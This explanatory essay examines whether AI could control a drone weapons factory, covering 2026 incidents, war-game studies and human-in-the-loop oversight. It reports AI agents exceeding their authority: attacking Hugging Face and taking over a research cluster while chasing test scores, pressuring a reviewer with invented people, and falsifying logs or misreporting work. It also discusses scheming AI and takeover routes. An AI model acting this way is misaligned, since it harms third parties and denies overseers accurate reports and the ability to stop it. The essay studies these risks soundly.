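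The ability to recover from mistakes helps more at some steps than at others. The AI can correct a schedule many times before anyone notices, and a failed weld ruins only one frame. But if a lorry full of armed drones reaches the wrong customer, discovering the mistake does not get the drones back.

Recovery also fails when the same misunderstanding affects both the work and the check. If the AI misreads a drawing and writes the inspection program from the same misreading, every drone with that fault will pass. Such errors are not independent but come in clusters, so for a given average error rate, a perfect month is more likely. But a bad month may contain thousands of identical defects, which is worse for an army than ten scattered ones.

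### Agents that exceeded their authority

To recover well from errors, an AI must be persistent and try another route when the first one fails. In July 2026, persistence led OpenAI's agents far outside their task. The company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using weaker safeguards than in the products it offers customers. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents obtained some private data and high-level access to several of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),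 and later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI says looking for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In either case, the agents wanted a passing score, but the attack did not improve their scores.

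Some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One paused for that reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, because it treated the message as authorisation. Others declined to take part. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This would be a concern for a plant manager who relied on the controlling AI's log of what it had built and shipped.

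OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. The hypothetical plant would make nearly 2,700 drones in that time.

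In OpenAI's defence, the agents were not set up the way its products are. After the incident, OpenAI measured the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure and found that ChatGPT's software and instructions can reduce it more than a hundredfold. It also says that its usual monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. METR did not check these claims. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and to read the transcripts they relied heavily on AI agents that they said were often unreliable. Even a rate a hundred times lower would matter in a plant whose AI makes thousands of decisions a month.

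Agents from a second company soon did something similar at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos agent. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

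AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to think no legitimate solution existed. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The limits of the agents' authority were not entirely clear either. OpenAI noted that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI intended everything else to be off limits, but it had not specifically told the agents to leave real people and outside websites alone. A human contractor would probably have understood this without being told.

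Clearer instructions do not fully solve the problem. In AISI's later simulations, published on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked other targets even after AISI told it explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may sometimes have detected that it was in a simulation.

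Other results for the same models differ widely. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model in an earlier set of AISI's cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both rankings could be right, because OpenAI used a range of alignment tests, while AISI used one kind of hard hacking task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Neither OpenAI's tests nor AISI's resemble running a factory, so a buyer would need results from tests that do.

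OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had also become less likely to leave work unfinished, and Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). This counts against the expectation that more capable models will automatically be safer to put in charge. It also shows that a developer can notice the problem before release and decide to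 stop.

### From a test server to a factory

None of these agents ran a factory, and most of the worrying results come from exercises in which people asked an AI to attack something. An agent with orders to build drones might never start looking for security flaws. Nobody can convert the 29.2 per cent figure into a rate per shift or per month, because it depends on the task, the instructions and which safeguards were missing.

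An AI is also more limited in a factory than on a computer network. Thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches at once on a server, but a plant has a fixed number of ovens and robot arms, and each failed attempt uses up material. Software errors usually show up within seconds, while a weak glue joint may hold until the drone is in the air. An AI that performs well with quick feedback could do worse in a plant, where some feedback takes weeks.

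The tests are more relevant to the plant's office work than to running its machines, because buying, changing designs and choosing customers happen in databases, emails and contracts, much like the work in which agents exceeded their authority. A production target can also become an impossible task. Suppose the AI is told to deliver 10,000 drones by the end of the month, but only 30,000 motors arrive, enough for 7,500. It should report the shortfall. It could instead buy motors from a supplier the owner has banned, loosen the inspection limits so that rejected motors pass, or record unfinished drones as finished. No published test shows how often a current model would do any of these things, and the incidents of 2026 justify running one before a plant relies on such a model.

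### Why an owner might hand over control

Speed is a strong argument for delegation. If a supplier cancels a delivery at two in the morning and the line stops, the invented plant loses more than 80 drones of production by waiting until eight for a manager. An AI with the authority to buy and schedule might find other parts and rearrange the week's batches in minutes. In a war that forces new designs every few weeks, such delays would keep recurring.

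Labour shortages are another reason to give an AI authority over the factory. The plant needs planners, buyers and engineers at all hours, and many of them would presumably need security clearance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related incentive for AI companies, which can pull further ahead of competitors by automating the work of their scarcest employees. Armies in an arms race would have much the same reason to automate their factories.

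Supporters of delegation are right that an AI should be compared with real employees, who also make mistakes, especially at night. If a tired planner got one decision in 200 wrong and the AI one in 1,000 (figures chosen only for illustration), the planner would have less than a 1 per cent chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error, while the AI would have a 37 per cent chance. An owner who insisted on the planner would then be choosing the less reliable decision-maker.

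But the comparison leaves out how far a mistake can spread. A planner's mistake usually spoils one batch, whereas an AI that adopts a wrong test limit applies it to every drone until someone notices. A human manager who wanted to send weapons to an unauthorized customer would probably need help from a storekeeper and a driver, and either might refuse. An AI that holds all seven kinds of authority may not need anyone's help. If it also misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some tests, the owner loses the information needed to take authority back.

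Rules may also be lacking for an arms maker that develops its own AI to control a factory. Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025 that there appeared to be no rules for AI systems used only inside the company that built them, and that such systems might have different safeguards and permissions from those sold to customers. OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 ran without protections that its customers' systems had. A secret weapons plant would be even harder for outsiders to examine.

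The case for delegation is therefore strongest for scheduling, where decisions are frequent, delay is expensive and most mistakes can be corrected the next day. An AI could probably do much of this work now, and perhaps also buy standard parts within a spending limit. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI could hold all seven kinds of authority over a plant for months without serious errors, so the second premise is true for only part of the job. Speed is a poor reason to let an AI choose the customers. If the plant ships once a day, a person who spends an hour checking each consignment delays the drones by an hour without slowing production.

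## Unchecked control and runaway automation

The third premise is that someone would grant an AI authority over a weapons factory. The fourth is that the checks on that authority would fail, or that someone would remove them. Both are mainly claims about what people would do. The word "runaway" tends to obscure this because people use it for at least four processes, only one of which requires an AI to disobey.

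### Four kinds of runaway

The security analyst Paul Scharre uses the example of a runaway gun, a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. This usually happens because a worn part no longer holds back the bolt, and the gunner has to break the ammunition belt or wait for it to run out. An autonomous weapon with faulty target recognition would be similar, except that it would also aim itself. If the invented plant's update server sent out faulty software, every drone that installed it would have the same fault. The damage would still have a limit, because an attack drone strikes only once and a small one usually flies for less than an hour.

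Production can also continue after the owner wants it to stop. An ordinary fault may keep the stop order from reaching the machines, or the AI may receive the order and disobey it, perhaps because stopping would mean missing its production target. Even if the AI disobeyed, the plant would run out of parts. With 40,000 motors in stock, it could make 10,000 more drones after the last delivery, so an owner who still controlled the bank account could limit the excess to about a month's output by refusing to pay for more parts. An owner who had also given the AI control of the money would first have to persuade a bank to stop payments or the suppliers to stop deliveries.

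The pressure towards an arms race, by contrast, is strongest when the machines are obedient. Suppose two states would both rather spend their money on something else. Each still has a reason to build drones, because it would be defenceless if only the other had them and would gain an advantage if the other had none. Both therefore build, and they end up poorer and no safer. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) adds that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, because fewer soldiers die and leaders lose less support at home. The paper expects this effect to grow as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die in each war. An unmanned factory would presumably strengthen it further, since a government could rearm without taking workers from other industries.

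States can sometimes leave an arms race. The United States and Russia, for example, have retired most of the nuclear warheads they had in the 1980s. But inspectors can count missile silos far more easily than small drones, and a state that cannot check its rival's stockpile has little reason to reduce its own.

The last kind of runaway is a *flash war*, in which automated forces escalate faster than leaders can react. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up in little more than half an hour. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine a military version in which governments write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets. Although every machine follows its rules, the fleets respond too forcefully, and one violation sets off a counterattack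 that crosses a deeper line on the other side. Any leader who tries to call it off looks weak at home.

The story is an invented illustration, not evidence, but some arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose that one drone strays across a border and that each side answers every attack with twice as many drones, 30 seconds later. After 13 replies, or six and a half minutes, the country that the first drone entered has launched

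2 + 8 + 32 + 128 + 512 + 2,048 + 8,192 = 10,922 drones,

which is more than the invented plant makes in a month. If each reply were instead a fifth smaller than the attack before it, the exchange would die out after about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 drones in total. Whether a flash war starts therefore depends heavily on the size of the automated replies, which people set in advance.

Thirty seconds is also very fast for small drones, which might need ten minutes to reach a target. If each side waited for an attack to arrive before responding, the same 13 replies would take more than two hours, giving leaders time to telephone each other. Flash wars are probably more plausible between computer networks or missile forces. Extra time does seem to help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours in the Cuban missile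 crisis would have been "filled with far more risks".

### Language models in simulated crises

A government might replace fixed rules with an AI that judges each case. Researchers have tested how language models would behave in that role, mostly in imaginary nuclear crises.

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models also fell into arms races. The arms-race result is most relevant to a factory whose AI sets its own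 production goals. The models tested are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another. They led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

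At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. The 95 per cent in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, because the paper gives the same figure for mutual nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models "routinely" cross the threshold to battlefield nuclear weapons.

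Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and never beat another model, but when games had a deadline it used them every time and won three quarters of the games. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have judged it restrained. A factory AI with a monthly target also works to a deadline, though nobody has shown that its behaviour would change in the same way.

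All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes Payne for still describing GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. Both games also ended immediately after the accident, so the model could not respond to it.

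A more general objection is that war games differ from real war. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, found his paper more carefully caveated than most of the headlines about it. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by a researcher who builds on the King's work, argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Models also face no real losses in a game, and the rules for winning may have rewarded aggression. Human players might have been aggressive too. Payne's games had no human players, but in a separate US–China war game from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

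Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

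The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. A game in Payne's study involved about 31 choices on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, independently, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47 per cent.

The chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent for the overall chance to reach 95 per cent. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest may come from the pressure of a continuing conflict.

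The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information.

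Even the language of the question can affect a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a conflict over an invented resource and asked for the next move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the question was presented as a move in an academic game, so refusals like these are a poor check on a weapon.

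None of these models commanded a drone fleet or ran a factory. The experiments are a good reason not to let a language model decide on attacks, but they provide little evidence about whether one would take over a plant.

### Three routes to unchecked control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The invented plant's owner would need four things to have it:

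- The power to change the goal, for instance from 10,000 drones a month to none.
- Accurate information about what the plant has built and shipped, and a way to act on it.
- Enough people, skill and equipment to deal with whatever goes wrong.
- An AI that pursues the owner's goal and not a conflicting one.

An owner can lose some of these and keep others. Control also exists at different levels, so a plant manager may no longer understand the schedule while the ministry still decides how many drones to buy.

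Gradual dependence on AI mainly erodes the people and skills needed to take back control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind competitors who do. Work then speeds up until only more AI can keep pace, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, nobody is willing to accept the losses that switching the system off would cause. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI might lose to one that has it. In this account, people lose control through steps that each save time or money, without ever deciding to give it up.

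At the hypothetical plant, the AI might begin by scheduling batches. When the war requires a new design every few weeks, the owner lets it buy parts too, because human buyers cannot keep up. The planners have little left to do and find other jobs. A year later, someone still signs for each consignment but no longer knows enough to refuse one. If the owner then needed eight weeks to hire and train new staff, returning the work to people would mean making about 18,000 fewer drones, which few commanders would accept during a war.

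The third premise could therefore come true without anyone deciding to put an AI in charge, and the fourth could come true because a check exists only on paper. The fifth would not follow, since the owner could still cut the power and accept the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue from incentives, but incentives can instead make companies more cautious. Anthropic made its AI shopkeeper ask a person before every purchase, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies evidently do hold back when they see a system fail. Dependence is more likely when the AI works well, because the owner then sees no reason to keep paying the people who could replace it.

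A person could deliberately seize power using machines that follow orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group stage a coup without the many helpers it would once have needed, who could refuse to take part. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose machines obeyed nobody else would not face such a refusal. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by humans as a danger separate from takeover by AI, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that robots that replace soldiers threaten representative government unless there are strong safeguards.

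The invented plant's director could have the AI record one drone in twenty as scrap and send it to a private store, diverting 500 drones a month, or 6,000 a year. An unmanned plant has few people who might notice. A head of government might not need to hide anything, and could dismiss the inspectors and move every approval to the president's office. An insider might also build a secret loyalty into the AI itself. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that power could accumulate undetected in AI companies and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

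In this case the third premise is true because the leader wants an AI that answers to one person, and the fourth is true because the leader removes the checks on purpose. But attack drones are not enough to run a country. They can destroy a barracks, but they cannot guard a ministry or collect taxes, and other armed units may fight back. The plotters would still need human help, though perhaps from far fewer people. This route requires the least from the AI of the three, because the AI only has to follow orders.

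The third route is an AI that acts on its own aims. Stix and colleagues describe "scheming" systems, which covertly and strategically pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. Such systems could gain access and resources through their normal work, which at a weapons plant would include buying motors and explosives. The owner would grant the AI this authority for ordinary business reasons, and the checks would fail because the AI falsified the records. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI hacking humanoid robots to get a foothold in the physical world, but an AI that ran a robot factory would already have one.

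The incidents of 2026 support parts of this story, but the agents involved broke rules to complete tasks that people had set. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. There is no publicly known case of an AI spending months secretly collecting weapons for a purpose of its own. An AI that tried to do this in a weapons plant would have to hide its plan through thousands of decisions, and a single stray invoice might expose it.

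### What a takeover would still need

Gradual dependence can happen entirely inside the plant because it involves no attack. Using the drones to seize power would require much more than a factory.

| Need | A leader with a loyal automated force | An AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and fuel | Can order utilities to keep supplying | Relies on a grid that people can disconnect |
| Explosives | Can take them from army stocks | Has to get orders past suppliers and officials |
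| Transport | Has military lorries and drivers | Has to hire hauliers or launch from the plant, within a small drone's short range |
| Command links | Can use the military network | Can load software at the plant, but needs radio links that opponents can jam |
| No effective resistance | Has to win over or defeat the other armed forces | Faces all of them, and its owner, once someone notices |

Obtaining explosives would be a serious obstacle for an AI acting on its own. If each drone carried one kilogram, to take an illustrative figure, a month's output of 10,000 drones would require ten tonnes. A leader could authorise that supply by signing an order, but an AI would have to deceive several organisations every month unless the owner had already given it a full store of explosives.

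Commanders also have their own reasons to keep control, because a weapon that ignores orders may ruin an operation or kill their own troops. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements do not cover drone factories. A commander's desire for control also offers no protection against a coup that the commander is planning.

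Foreign rivals might intervene too. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give a rival dominance, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They point out that an enemy could easily spot a large AI project in the desert by satellite and could attack it. The same is true of a plant that takes in 40,000 motors a month, and armies have bombed weapons factories in many wars.

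This reply is weaker if production is spread out, as in Ukraine's workshops or Machina's container factories. Rivals also do not always act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In peacetime, bombing another country's factory could start the war the attacker wanted to avoid. Rivals may therefore be a useful last resort against one large plant, but its owner cannot rely on them as a check.

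People have so far been able to reverse most losses of control over AI. AISI and OpenAI, for instance, stopped their agents once they noticed the attacks. A factory owner could similarly replace an AI's schedule or cancel its orders, but drones that have left the plant are harder to recover. The fourth premise is therefore more likely to hold where one person controls the AI, the explosives and the lorries than where separate people do.

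## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Dividing control of a plant among several people helps only if each of them can stop something in time. Armies and engineers use the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to describe how much a person can stop. In practice, these arrangements differ mainly in what happens when that person does nothing.

- *Human in the loop*: the system acts only after a person approves the particular action. Without an answer, it waits.
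- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Without an answer, it goes ahead.
- *Human out of the loop*: the system acts and no person can intervene in time. An answer would make no difference.

The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* quotes similar categories from Human Rights Watch, a campaign group. The last category covers robots that use force "without any human input or interaction". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) also uses "off the loop" to mean that people are entirely absent. The definition above is wider because it includes a weapon whose crew is at the controls but has no time to react. According to the Future of Life Institute, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report also counted people as effectively out of the loop if their supervision was limited enough.

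The term "in the loop" describes a person's role in a particular decision, and one machine may make many decisions. Just Security points out that a mine and a toaster both leave people out of the loop once someone has activated them. A vehicle that steers itself may still let a person choose the destination. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, notes that many people say "in the loop" without defining which loop they mean.

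### One weapon, three arrangements

The Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can work in all three ways. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes its two settings in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it, so the same person at the same console is now on the loop.

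An operator with the power to stop a weapon system can still be out of the loop in practice, without any change to the system's settings, if it fires before they can identify the target. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give 10 to 60 seconds as the time needed to identify an aircraft. If identification takes 30 seconds and the system fires after 20, the operator has to decide whether to stop it before knowing what the aircraft is.

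The Phalanx, a gun that US warships carry against incoming missiles, is harder to classify. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that people switch such weapons on in an emergency. If the crew can also switch the gun off, they are on the loop. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew is probably out of the loop for any single burst, and their main decision is whether to switch the gun on.

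A remotely flown drone has a pilot in the loop only while its radio link works. If the link fails, the drone follows the rules in its software. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* noted that nobody had made clear whether Taranis, a British experimental combat drone, would circle, fly home or do something else if it lost its link.

A small attack drone might keep flying towards a truck that its pilot had marked. The pilot was in the loop for choosing the target but is out of the loop for calling off the attack. If the software is also allowed to look for a new target when the truck drives away, nobody is in the loop for that choice. These two versions of the drone might differ by only one setting, which the invented plant's update server could change after delivery.

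### What a supervisor needs

Putting a person in front of a screen does not create a check. Hawley writes that US air-defence systems have long had to remain under "positive human control", and that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A supervisor needs at least six things:

- *Information* about the target or order, preferably from a source other than the machine under supervision.
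- *Understanding* of what the system will do next, including what each command sets off.
- *Time* to compare the evidence before the action becomes irreversible.
- *Authority* to refuse without first asking someone else.
- *A working stop*, meaning a command that still reaches the machine when an enemy is jamming the radio.
- *No penalty* for using it. Someone who gets into trouble for every false alarm will soon stop raising them.

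A supervisor who can veto attacks may not have time to review them all. Suppose one person supervises 40 drones that each find a target at the same moment, and has the same 10 seconds to veto any of the attacks. If each review takes 6 seconds, the supervisor can finish only one, and the other 39 attacks go ahead without a full review. A second supervisor would add only one more review. Reviewing every attack would take 40 supervisors, or one supervisor with four minutes.

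If the drones needed approval instead, the supervisor would still finish one review, but the other 39 drones would hold their fire. That is clearly better near a school, but a ship facing 40 incoming missiles could be sunk while its defences waited for approval.

Sharkey argues that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. If he is right, a supervisor with six seconds cannot review anything properly. He appeals to a century of psychological research but names no study, and he helped found a campaign against such weapons, so the one-minute limit is best read as a rule of thumb. Still, six seconds might be enough to recognise the outline of a tank, but it is hardly enough to identify the people beside it.

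If the 40 requests arrived evenly over an hour, one every 90 seconds, the same person could spend a full minute on each. Commanders can therefore make supervision easier by limiting how many weapons act at once.

Armies have been reducing the number of people per decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps to find targets. With it, 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the workload was the same, each person was responsible for more than a hundred times as much of it.

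### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile systems shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. They destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal (2004). In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot's radar after the system had targeted the jet.

The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of a "friend or foe" signal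 from the Tornado.

Commanders then left the Patriots in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18.

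The director had the authority to prevent the launch, but either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. The extra check had made this mistake easier to make, because "ready" now amounted to "fire". An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley puts most of the blame on the Army, which taught crews to trust the system and, after the 1991 Gulf War, cut their training and experience. A general asked him how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of watching, and that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". He had been warning the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so his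 reputation was at stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry also cited the automation and the rules around it.

### Gaza and the 20-second review

Reports from Gaza suggest that a person in the loop can be as weak a check as the person on the loop of a Patriot in automatic mode. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said used AI to mark people as suspected militants. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and the army knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

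The Israeli military (IDF) denied this in its reply to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Officers under pressure may not have followed that requirement. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military also does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

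RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully judge the disputed claims without access to the military's systems. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also traced the killing to human decisions. If they are right, a longer review by each analyst might have changed little.

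If the officers' account is accurate, one name in ten was wrong, or about 3,700 on a list of 37,000. The review would have been poorly suited to catching these mistakes, because checking that a target is a man does not show that he is the right man. One person could get through the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds per name, while a hundred analysts would need about 23 shifts at half an hour per name. An Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. These numbers suggest that it would have been slow and expensive, but probably feasible if half an hour per name was enough.

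### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

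People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an AI. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be true, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also had little reason to reject advice, since they did barely better than guessing even in practice rounds with no time limit, getting 2.65 out of 5 right on average.

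For their 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had been to university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for skill and other differences. Training may explain the gap, though the researchers say they cannot prove it.

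Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. This figure is doubtful because their count seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 520 such rounds, and they count 516.

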